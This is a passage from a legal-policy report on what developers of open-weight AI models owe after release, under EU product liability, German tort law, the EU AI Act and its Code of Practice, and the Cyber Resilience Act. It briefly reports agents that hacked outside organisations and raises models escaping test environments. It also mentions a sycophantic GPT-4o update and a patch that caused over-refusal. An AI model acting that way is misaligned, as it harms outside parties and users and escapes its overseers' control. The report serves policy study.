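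The release must also be non-commercial. Uploading a model to an open repository doesn't by itself make the release commercial, but a free release can still be commercial. For example, a cloud company that gives away a model to attract customers would probably be acting commercially. Supplying software in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A developer that collected email addresses only to send security fixes would have a good argument that the exclusion still applied, but not if it also used the addresses for advertising.

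If a company builds excluded weights into a product it sells, the company is liable for damage caused by a defect in the weights, but the group that released them is not. The company is liable even if it downloaded the model for free and knew little about its training. If the original release was commercial, the injured person may be able to claim the full amount from either the company or the developer. Whichever pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law.

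| Situation | Whom an injured person could claim against under the directive |
|---|---|
| A volunteer group releases free, open-source weights, and a company sells a product containing them | The company |
| A developer releases defective weights commercially, and a company sells a product containing them | The company and the developer |
| A firm substantially modifies commercially released weights, adds a defect and sells the result | The firm, and the developer only if it had control over the change |
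| A criminal privately removes a model's safeguards | Probably nobody, though other laws apply to the criminal |

Developers cannot avoid these claims with a licence disclaimer, because contract terms cannot limit what they owe an injured person. If a developer is outside the EU, the victim may also be able to claim against the product's importer.

This arrangement gives the company that sells the final product a strong reason to test free model weights, subscribe to warnings and install fixes. A non-commercial developer has no comparable reason to issue those warnings and fixes. That may be fair to volunteers, but they may be the only people who know about the fault.

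### The German duty to keep watching

German general tort law imposes a separate duty, which the directive leaves in place. *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers* (Schwenzer, 1987) traces it to a 1940 case about a wholesaler that imported taxi parts from the United States and assembled them. The brakes had a design fault that the wholesaler could not at first have recognised, but customers later began to complain. The court held that once the wholesaler recognised the danger, it had to do everything that could reasonably be expected to avert it.

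In a 1981 case about a fungicide to which a fungus had become resistant, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that makers of mass-produced goods must actively look for dangers in their products. The court said they must watch for harmful properties that are not yet known, find out about dangerous consequences of use, and follow scientific and technical developments in their field. It held that they owe this duty to the general public as well as to their customers.

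The court extended the duty in its Honda decision of December 1986, which concerned a handlebar fairing made by another company. A maker must watch accessories that its product needs or that it has provided for. It must also watch other companies' accessories if they are so widely used that an incompatibility would make its own product unsafe for customers. The duty can also fall on a foreign maker's German sales company if that company is the maker's only representative in the country. If an American or Chinese developer has a single German subsidiary, that subsidiary might therefore face a claim.

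Adapters are most like the fairing, because an adapter works only with the original weights and may be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with them. If half of a coding model's users loaded the same adapter, and it made the model's code less secure, the Honda decision would be a good argument that the developer should have noticed and warned them. The same could apply to a popular program for running the model if the program's settings switch off a safeguard.

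A fine-tuned or merged model is a weaker fit because its publisher has replaced the original weights with altered ones, and its users may never have dealt with the original developer. But the derivative still contains the developer's work, and a fault may come from both the original weights and the changes. A German court could plausibly extend the duty to a few very popular derivatives, especially if the developer promoted them. Extending it to thousands of obscure ones would be much harder, because the Honda test depends on common use. That limit would suit developers, who can find popular derivatives on public hubs but can't see private copies.

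The German duty is also based on fault, so a developer that monitored sensibly and missed something would not breach it. But the directive's exclusion for free software does not apply to national tort law. It is unclear whether a court would hold a volunteer who releases free weights to a duty designed for manufacturers.

### A warning, a repair or an order

When Schwenzer wrote, German courts and scholars disagreed about what a maker must do once it discovers a danger. Schwenzer argued that a warning is enough if nobody could have known of the danger at the time of sale, but that a maker who was careless in designing or producing the product should repair or recall it. Otherwise the maker could save money on production, warn its customers later and leave them with the cost. In 1966, for instance, a Stuttgart court ordered the maker of faulty roof slabs to pay for their removal, because lumps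 of concrete were falling off and endangering people. This argument would support a duty to publish corrected weights for the coding model if proper testing would have revealed the insecure code before release.

Schwenzer treats what a maker owes to the people its product endangers or injures as a separate question from the power of public authorities to order warnings and recalls. The Product Liability Directive gives people a right to compensation after they suffer damage, but nobody can use it to force a developer to publish a fix. A regulator with the right powers can act before anyone is hurt. If it orders a recall, courts can take the order into account in a later claim, but they may not presume from it that the product was defective. Even if the developer obeyed the order and took down every file it controlled, someone injured by an old copy of a model that was defective from the start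 could still claim compensation.

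## What does the EU AI Act require after an open release?

The EU AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, fine them and ask them to recall a model.

A developer's duties under the EU AI Act after an open release depend mainly on how capable the model is. The Act requires very little for an ordinary open-source model. But the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, must keep assessing and reducing risks and must report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

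### Exemptions for open-source models

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation up to date for regulators and maintain information about the model's capabilities and limitations for companies that intend to build it into their products. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

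Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide either kind of documentation. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these exemptions exist because open models support research and are already transparent.

The duty to inform companies that build on a model is the closest thing in Article 53 to a duty to warn. In the flaw case, the developer of a closed coding model would probably have to add the insecure code to its list of limitations, but an open-source developer would not. The Commission's reasoning for this exemption is weak, because people who download the weights can't tell just by looking at them that the model writes unsafe login pages.

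To qualify, the developer must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The developer also can't charge for the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* says that collecting personal data in exchange for access counts as charging, unless the data is used only for security and brings no commercial gain. A mailing list used only for security warnings would probably be allowed, as under the Product Liability Directive.

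### Models with systemic risk

Under the Act, a systemic risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm, for instance to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk if their capabilities or impact are equivalent.

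OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably falls below the threshold. Its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. That gives an upper estimate of

2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train, well above the threshold. But Meta released it in 2024, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that reached the EU market before August 2, 2025.

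The exemptions for open-source developers end once a model has systemic risk, probably because openness can partly replace documentation but not the work of reducing that risk. If anything, a developer of open weights has more of that work to do, because other people can remove the model's safeguards.

*Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, sets out four further duties for developers of these models. They must test the model, including by trying to defeat its safeguards, and assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

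A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue to the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk (European Commission, 2025). The Commission holds that such a model still needs continuous assessment and mitigation, a position that is especially sensible for open weights.

The Commission's guidelines also cover how long these duties last. They treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through its "development, market availability, and use", even if the developer later fine-tunes, compresses or corrects it. A successor trained from scratch would be a new model.

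This suggests that a developer cannot end its duties by taking down the download page, because people are still using the model. But the European Commission expects its standard for the "most advanced" models to rise over time and is reviewing the compute threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. An old open model could therefore leave the category while people still use it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

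### When does a modifier become a provider?

The Act places these duties on a model's "provider", which for an open release is normally the developer. Someone who modifies the model can also become a provider, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its guidelines also give substitute thresholds for modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure.

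Few modifiers will come close to the one-third threshold. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or more than 900,000 hours on an H100 running at full speed. Renting eight H100s for a day provides 192 hours. A modifier that exceeds the threshold can limit its documentation to its own changes and new training data. But if the original was among the most advanced models, the Commission presumes that the modified version is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for that version, including risk assessment and incident reporting.

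The compute test makes sense for a small firm that adapts a model to its customers' needs, but it works badly for the removal of safeguards, which can greatly increase the risk of misuse with very little computing power. The Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, because the one-third figure is only an indication. But according to its FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. If someone removes a model's safeguards, the original developer would therefore usually be the only one with duties under Articles 53 and 55.

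### Who has signed the Code of Practice?

Article 55 doesn't specify how a developer should monitor a model or how many days count as undue delay, but the Code of Practice does for developers who choose to sign it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. Another company, xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter.

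Several signatories of the Code release open weights, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta are not on the list of signatories. Meta said that it would not sign. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, and must show the Commission by "alternative adequate means" that they comply. Signing makes it easier to show compliance, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

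The AI Act requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to report incidents without undue delay, but the exact deadlines come from the voluntary Code. A developer that never signed the Code would not breach it by taking three weeks to report a death, but would have to explain why this was not undue delay. The Commission would probably compare the three weeks with the ten days that signatories have.

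### How the Code applies to public weights

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers systemic risk. The drafters assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. The chapter covers hosted and open models, but some of its measures suit open weights better than others do.

Measure 3.5 is about monitoring after release. Signatories must take into account a list of example methods, several of which work without access to users' machines:

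- watch software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use;
- collect information about breaches of the model's terms of use, and about incidents that follow;
- offer anonymous reporting channels and rewards for finding faults;
- talk regularly to people whom the model affects.

A signatory that runs its own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products. But the Code does not require it to find private copies.

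Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is as safe as one they have already assessed. An open download provides the most capable version. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards could be more useful for studying misuse, because evaluators could learn roughly what criminals' modified copies can do. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

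Under Measure 4.2, signatories may go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable or soon will be, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risks again. It could, for example, restrict a model by changing the licence, which might influence companies that download the model later but would do little to stop a criminal who already has the file.

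The Code is more useful before an open release. Signatories need a safety margin that accounts for people getting around safeguards, and Measure 5.1 calls for safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks, depending on how the developer plans to distribute the model. One of the measure's examples is keeping the weights private at first. A developer could run the model as a hosted service for several months, see how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

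Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models from theft until they publish the weights or securely delete them. Ending protection makes sense for weights that anyone can download, but developers sometimes keep more dangerous versions private, such as the ones OpenAI fine-tuned to test gpt-oss-120b's worst-case abilities. If a developer of a model with systemic risk did the same, a literal reading of Commitment 6 might end protection for those versions too, because the Commission treats a developer's fine-tunes as the same model. A better reading would end the duty only for the weights that are public.

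An open release can also reduce other developers' security duties. A signatory doesn't have to meet Commitment 6 for a model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights. As open models improve, more closed models could fall outside the commitment.

Before release, each signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report if it has good reason to believe the justification no longer holds. A serious incident, a near miss or a major change in how people use the model could each be such a reason. The signatory normally sends the update to the AI Office within five business days of finalizing it.

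Signatories must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip this update in any of three situations:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act have not changed since the last report;
- they will release a more capable model within a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model they have already assessed.

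Other people may connect an open model to new tools or find ways to make it more capable, so a developer should not be able to claim the first exception indefinitely just because the published file never changes. The six-month rule also stops applying when a model is no longer among the developer's most capable, even if it is still the most widely used, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 was long after its successor appeared. The developer would still have to update the report if new evidence undermined its conclusions.

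These reports go to the AI Office, and signatories publish summaries only "as necessary". The AI Office could therefore learn about a serious problem months before the people running the model do.

### A serious incident involving a derivative

Under Commitment 9, signatories must send a first report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, by a deadline that depends on the harm.

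| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadlines start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. They also apply if the signatory has no proof but suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm.

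Suppose a developer has signed the Code and released an open model with systemic risk, and criminals use a derivative of the model to attack a hospital. The dates below are invented.

| Date | What happens | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 | A stranger uploads a derivative without safeguards | Include it in the risk assessment, if monitoring finds it |
| March 1 | Criminals use the derivative to break into a hospital's network and lock its records | Nothing yet, because it doesn't know |
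| March 10 | A security company publishes a report that names the derivative but not its parent | Review such reports as part of its monitoring |
| March 17 | A researcher sends good evidence that the derivative comes from the developer's model | Start counting the days |
| March 22 | Five days have passed | Submit the first report |
| April 19 | Four weeks have passed since the first report | Submit an update |
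| May 17 | Another four weeks have passed | Submit a second update |
| May 20 | The hospital has recovered and the incident is resolved | Begin the final report |
| July 19 | Sixty days have passed since the incident was resolved | Submit the final report |
| July 19, 2032 | Five years have passed since the final report | It may delete the documentation completed that day |

If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the first report would be due on March 19. If the developer learned on March 24 that a patient had died, a strict count from March 17 would leave three days to report the death.

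The week between March 10 and March 17 shows a weakness in the rule. The developer might have recognised the derivative if it had read the security company's report carefully. A signatory that never looked would break the Code's requirement to review media reports, research papers and incident databases, but it could still argue that the five days had not begun. American law on post-sale warnings is stricter on this point because it covers risks that a seller ought to know about.

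The first report would have to give the dates of the attack, describe the harm and the chain of events, and identify the model involved, with evidence of its involvement. It would also describe the developer's response and recommend action by the authorities. The developer can learn some of this from the hospital and the security company. If the derivative is still online, the developer can also download it and test whether it can carry out a similar attack.

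The final report would be harder, because it must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. The developer of a hosted model could look these up in its own records, but here any records would be on the attackers' machine. The developer may never find out who the attackers were, what they typed, whether they also used other models, or how many other groups have the same derivative. The Code allows for such gaps, since signatories report to the best of their knowledge and record what information they don't yet have.

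The duty to report incidents is better read as covering derivatives made by other people. A developer might object that a stranger's derivative is not "their model", and the guidelines do treat another party's changes differently from the developer's own. But the Code covers a model's indirect involvement in an incident, and signatories must make it easier for people who modify their models to report incidents. If derivatives didn't count, often nobody would have to report an incident involving one under Article 55, since few modifiers become providers.

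In the flaw case, this reporting duty applies only if the coding model has systemic risk. If a smaller open-source model wrote the faulty code that shut down the hospital, Article 55 would not require its developer to report the incident.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91 and test a model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover of €100 million, and €3 billion for one with a turnover of €100 billion.

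The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its enforcement powers only if they fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It first used these powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed this first use of the powers but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The companies may well include developers of open-weight models.

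On September 11, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), a journalist asked the Commission how it was responding. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but he did not announce a recall. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the remark from a report by the news agency AFP and points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

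By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. It does not concern open weights, and no enforcement case involving open weights seems to have become public by early December.

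A future case might well begin with a complaint, because neither the Commission nor the developer can see how a model is used privately. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes three channels: for the public, for companies that build on a model, and for whistleblowers. A company that finds a dangerous fault in an open model with systemic risk could use the company channel if the developer refused to document it.

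### What could a recall achieve?

Article 3 of the Act defines a recall for AI systems, the finished products that people use, but not for the models inside them. A recall is any measure *aiming* to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. If the same meaning applies to models, a developer could recall a model without getting every copy back, as long as it took suitable steps toward that end.

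The text in the European Commission's *Article 93* speaks of a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. For a hosted model, the developer could comply by switching it off in the EU. For downloaded weights, the Commission could ask the developer to:

- take down its own files, but leave a page that explains why;
- ask hubs and hosting companies to remove or disable their copies;
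- notify registered users and the publishers of known derivatives;
- publish a corrected version, if one would help;
- report what it did and how the others responded.

Like a voluntary takedown, these steps would help much more in the flaw case than in the misuse case.

The Commission addresses an Article 93 request to the model's provider, so the request does not bind a hub, a stranger who reposts the file or somebody with a private copy. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* gives the Act's definition of making a model available on the market, which covers commercial supply on the EU market, whether paid or free. A developer asked to restrict that availability could therefore block downloads from the EU and still offer the weights elsewhere, and a European user could get them from a foreign mirror.

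A request to "recall all copies" would be hard to enforce. The developer could show that it had tried and argue that it was not negligent, and the Commission would have to keep any fine proportionate. A request that listed specific steps with deadlines would be much harder to dispute.

Before making a request, the AI Office can also open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers measures to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. This may be the most promising option for open weights. For example, a developer could commit to warning the publishers of its 100 most popular derivatives within a week, or to testing those derivatives every three months. The Commission could check whether the developer had kept either commitment, but it could not check that every copy of the weights was gone.

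## Could software security support rules serve as a model?

In the flaw case, the EU AI Act may require almost nothing of the developer, because an ordinary open-source coding model does not have systemic risk. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers far more everyday products, from baby monitors to video editors. It will require companies that commercially supply software or connected devices to deal with security flaws for years afterwards. Most of the duties start on December 11, 2027, but since September 11, 2026, companies have had to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

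### From release to the end of support

Before releasing a product, its maker must assess the security risks and set a support period, the time for which it must handle vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker could exploit). The period should match how long people are likely to use the product, given its purpose and what users reasonably expect. The maker may also consider how long competitors support similar products. The minimum is five years unless people will probably use the product for less time, as with a contact-tracing app made for a pandemic. Operating systems usually need longer support. The maker must record its reasoning, and the European Commission can set minimum periods for categories of product if makers keep choosing periods that are too short.

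Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. If technically feasible, the maker must also show users a notice when that date comes.

During the support period, the maker must list the product's components, test its security regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Security updates must be free, come with an explanation and, where feasible, arrive separately from updates that change what the product does. Once a fix is out, the maker must publish details of the vulnerability, but it can wait until users have had a chance to install the fix if publishing earlier would be too risky. Each update must stay available for at least ten years. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

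The reporting deadlines are much shorter. When a company learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The company must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain what they can do. The reporting duties cover products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026).

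The Commission's July 27, 2026 guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act is not binding and changed no duty or deadline, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Under the guidance, the 24 hours begin when an initial assessment gives the company a reasonable degree of certainty. A similar test would suit AI developers, since a first report of strange output is often ambiguous.

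The United Kingdom has a much lighter rule on support periods. Since April 29, 2024, makers of consumer connected devices, such as smart televisions and security cameras, have had to publish the minimum time for which they will provide security updates, with an end date. The law sets no minimum length for that period, so a maker can comply by publishing a very short one. The rule helps buyers compare products but doesn't ensure that any of them has adequate support.

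### Are weights software?

The Cyber Resilience Act does not mention model weights. It defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* explains that computer code generally means either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language. Weights are numbers that a separate program uses in its calculations, so they are neither. On this reading, the program is software and the weights are data.

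The law firm BCLP reads the definition more broadly, to include all code that lets someone give a computer instructions. A court might also find it artificial to regulate the small program that runs a model but not the 60 GiB file that determines what the model does. But the narrow reading fits the wording better. Calling weights a "component" wouldn't change this, because a component also has to be software or hardware.

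The law can still apply to weights indirectly. Many releases include code, such as scripts that load the model, and that code is software. A company that sells an application with a model inside must also handle vulnerabilities in the whole application, so it could hardly ignore one that came from the weights.

If weights do count as software, open-weight models are more likely to fall under the rules than hosted ones. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the final guidance covers software users download or install and operate themselves, and generally excludes software they only access remotely. This is awkward because only the developer of a hosted model can push a fix to every user. The Commission may later publish guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together.

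The support duties would not cover most older releases. A product that reached the EU market before December 11, 2027 is covered only if somebody substantially modifies it on or after that date. Under the draft guidance, a company that offers a program for download puts a "virtually infinite number of copies" on the market at once. The duties would therefore not cover a model released in November 2027, even for somebody who first downloaded it in 2030.

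The definitions also fit the two running cases badly. In the flaw case, attackers exploit the program that the model wrote, not the model. The company that sells the program would have to fix it, but the model's developer could argue that its own product has no vulnerability. That argument would be harder to make about a coding model that reveals passwords whenever it reads a file with hidden instructions.

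The 24-hour reporting duty would probably not apply in the misuse case. It applies only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker exploited a vulnerability in a system "without permission of the system owner", and a criminal who removes the safeguards from a copy on his own computer is the system owner.

### Sellers, stewards and contributors

The European Commission explains that the Cyber Resilience Act covers open-source software only if somebody supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A company that charges for open-source software, or gives it away to sell something else, has the full duties of a manufacturer, while a volunteer who contributes code to somebody else's project has none. According to Orrick, the guidance places responsibility on whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution.

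Between these two groups are open-source stewards, organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use without selling it. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* says that the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after Log4j, is very probably one. A steward has to:

- write a security policy that encourages developers to handle vulnerabilities well and share information about them;
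- cooperate with the authorities when they ask;
- report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in developing the software;
- report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development, and tell users about them.

Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules. On a literal reading, a steward also has to tell only the authorities about an exploited vulnerability, and not users, unless there has been an incident on its own systems. That would be a poor rule to copy for weights, since users most need the information.

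The European Union gave stewards their own category because companies build free components into products they sell, so a flaw in one component can spread widely. Lawmakers also wanted individuals, universities and small companies to keep publishing free software. Contributors are exempt partly because a volunteer who can't decide when the next version comes out can't promise a fix by a deadline.

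Much of the burden therefore falls on companies that use free components commercially. They must check components before including them and, if they find a vulnerability, fix it in their own product. They must also report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix they write. This could work well for AI. A company that trained an open coding model to stop writing insecure code could send the model's developer its adapter or test prompts, although it might have to leave out training examples that contained customers' code.

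Few of today's large AI developers would qualify as stewards. Many open-weight models are not open-source software in the required sense, and a cloud company that releases weights to attract customers could easily count as a manufacturer. However, Orrick reports that a company offering both a paid and a free version of open-source software has only a steward's duties for the free one. A developer that sells a hosted version of its open model might try to use this rule, but it would first have to show that the free release was open-source and not a way to make money from its other services.

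Most open-source projects also have no steward, because no company or foundation is behind them, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*, which reports on an open-source working group's white paper. The Eclipse Foundation (2026), which supports open-source projects, wrote in January that the community was still defining the role.

### A support regime for weights

The existing definitions fit weights so badly that legislators who wanted similar rules for models would probably have to write new definitions. They could still borrow much of the structure of the software rules.

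| Rule for software | Possible rule for weights |
|---|---|
| Support for the expected time of use, usually at least five years | A declared support period, perhaps until two years after the developer last offers the version |
| A contact for reporting vulnerabilities | A contact for reporting harmful behaviour as well as security flaws |
| Free security updates with an explanation | An advisory for every confirmed serious flaw, and a free repair if one works |
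| A clear end date | An end date on the model's page and in a form that other software can read |
| Notice to authorities and users before the maker closes | The same notice, and a handover to a steward if one is willing |

Five years would probably be too long for most models. Developers often release a new model within months, and few would want to retrain one from five years ago. But the time between releases is a bad guide to how long people use a model, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Llama 3 showed.

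The start of the support period matters as much as its length. If the period runs from the day the maker first offers a program, someone who downloads it in the 59th month of a five-year period gets one month of support. Counting from the day the developer *last* offers a version would be fairer to late users and would give developers a reason to stop promoting old models. The rule shouldn't push them into deleting old versions, though. The Cyber Resilience Act lets makers keep public archives of old versions if they clearly explain the risks of unsupported software. A similar exception would let researchers get the original weights without extending the support period.

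The EU rules also sensibly let a software maker stop fixing older versions if their users can get the newest one for free and don't have to pay to adapt their hardware and software. A successor model that runs on the same graphics card might pass this test, but one that needs twice the memory would not. The test should also count the cost of repeating fine-tuning, which can easily exceed the cost of a new graphics card. A developer whose successor failed the test would have to offer a repair for the old model or keep warning people about it.

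Publishers of derivatives would need duties too. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the modified part, or of the whole product if the change affects its overall security. A company that sells a fine-tuned model could likewise become responsible for supporting it. The original developer would then have to send the company its advisories and repairs, but would not have to test every derivative.

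The rules for developers that close are the hardest to copy. A software maker that is shutting down must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. The recitals also suggest that makers consider releasing source code when support ends, so that others can keep fixing the product. Open weights are already public, but a new steward would also need the developer's test prompts, its list of contacts and control of the model's page. The training data would also help, if the developer could lawfully share it.

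The steward could be a foundation, a model hub or a group of companies that host the model. A hosting company has the clearest reason to volunteer, because its customers would benefit from the repairs. Obscure models may attract no volunteers, and threatening stewards with fines would make them even harder to find. If nobody volunteers, a permanent notice that the model is unsupported may be the best available result.

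### Three years of support for the coding model

Suppose a company releases the faulty coding model in March 2028 and promises support until March 2031. In October 2028, a researcher uses the published contact to report that the model often leaves login pages open to attack. The company gives the model 300 login tasks and finds the mistake in 60 of the answers.

The developer warns the main hosting companies and publishers of derivatives, and publishes an advisory a week later. The advisory lists the affected versions, explains how to check code the model has already written, and recommends a system prompt that reduces the problem. In December the developer releases corrected weights, with results for the 300 tasks and a standard set of ordinary programming tasks. It also offers a small adapter for firms that don't want to repeat their fine-tuning, and says which derivatives it has tested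 with the adapter.

In 2030 the developer loses interest in coding models and finds a hosting company willing to act as steward. The steward takes over the contact and the model's page. It finds one more serious flaw but can't repair it without the training data, so it publishes a warning and recommends a different model. In March 2031, the steward updates the page to say that support has ended.

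This would be a clear improvement on current practice, mostly because people would know where to report problems and where to look for warnings. It would also help companies choose between similar models, since one might have three years of support left and the other none. Even a UK-style rule that only required developers to publish an end date for support would give buyers that information. But the warnings would not reach everyone, and the developer might not find a repair that works.

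### Bugs with a location, and faults without one

A programmer fixing an ordinary software bug can often find the lines that caused it, change them, and run a test that failed before and now passes. When a model tends to write insecure login code, there are no such lines to change. The tendency may come from thousands of training examples and depend on how the user words the request. A fix usually makes the mistake less frequent without eliminating it, so the developer has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

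Testing can't settle this completely. If the corrected model makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, the highest error rate *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

Even if a repaired model passes 300 tests without an error, its true error rate could still be about 1%. If people asked the model for a million login pages a year, as many as 10,000 could contain the mistake. The 1% figure assumes that the tests resemble real requests, which is doubtful for a model that people use in many ways. Advisories for weights should therefore give the error rate before and after the repair instead of marking a flaw as "fixed".

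Some software vulnerabilities are also hard to fix cleanly, especially those that come from a product's basic design. The Cyber Resilience Act partly allows for this by letting makers use other corrective measures as well as updates. If a model's fault can't be trained out, the developer could recommend a scanner that checks the code, or advise people not to use the model for login pages.

Updates are riskier for models, too. A software maker can usually separate a security fix from new features, but retraining a model to write safer login pages may change how it writes everything else. The safety patch that Han and Takahashi tested made some models refuse more harmless requests. The software rule requiring automatic security updates by default, where applicable, would therefore be a mistake for many weights. A hospital that had tested one version of a model could be running another the next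 morning. Automatic updates can also spread a new fault, as happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

It would be better to notify users automatically and let them decide when to switch. Adoption would be slower, but a company could run its own tests on the new weights before switching. The developer should also archive the old version in case the repair causes a worse problem.

### What should end with support?

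An end date for support makes the most sense when the people who keep using an old product bear much of the risk. A company that knows its accounting program is no longer supported can pay for a replacement or accept the risk. Even then, developers sometimes issue fixes after the end date, as Microsoft did for Windows XP.

When a model is misused, the harm falls mainly on people who never chose it. A model that can help somebody commit fraud on the last day of support can still do so the next day. Some dangerous abilities matter less over time, for example when software companies fix the flaws that a model can exploit, but others may remain dangerous for decades. A fixed support period doesn't account for this difference, and announcing its end might even attract criminals who assume that nobody is watching any more.

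The Cyber Resilience Act separates repair from reporting to some extent. The duty to fix vulnerabilities lasts for the support period, but the article on reporting exploited vulnerabilities sets no end date. The reporting duty also covers products sold before December 2027, which may never have had a support period under the Act. Rules for weights could similarly let a developer stop retraining or patching a model after a published date, but still require the developer to pass on credible evidence of serious danger to the people who could act on it.

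## Which continuing duties have been adopted or proposed elsewhere?

Outside the European Union, lawmakers have adopted very few duties that continue after a developer publishes weights. The clearest, in California and New York, mostly require developers to report disasters to the state. Standards bodies, companies and nonprofits have written guidance and promises about warnings, monitoring and repairs, but these are much harder to enforce.

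### Two American states and a vetoed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down completely, but the bill's definition of a full shutdown covered only training and the models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A developer that had released a model's weights could have complied by switching off its own servers, even if other people kept running the model. The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

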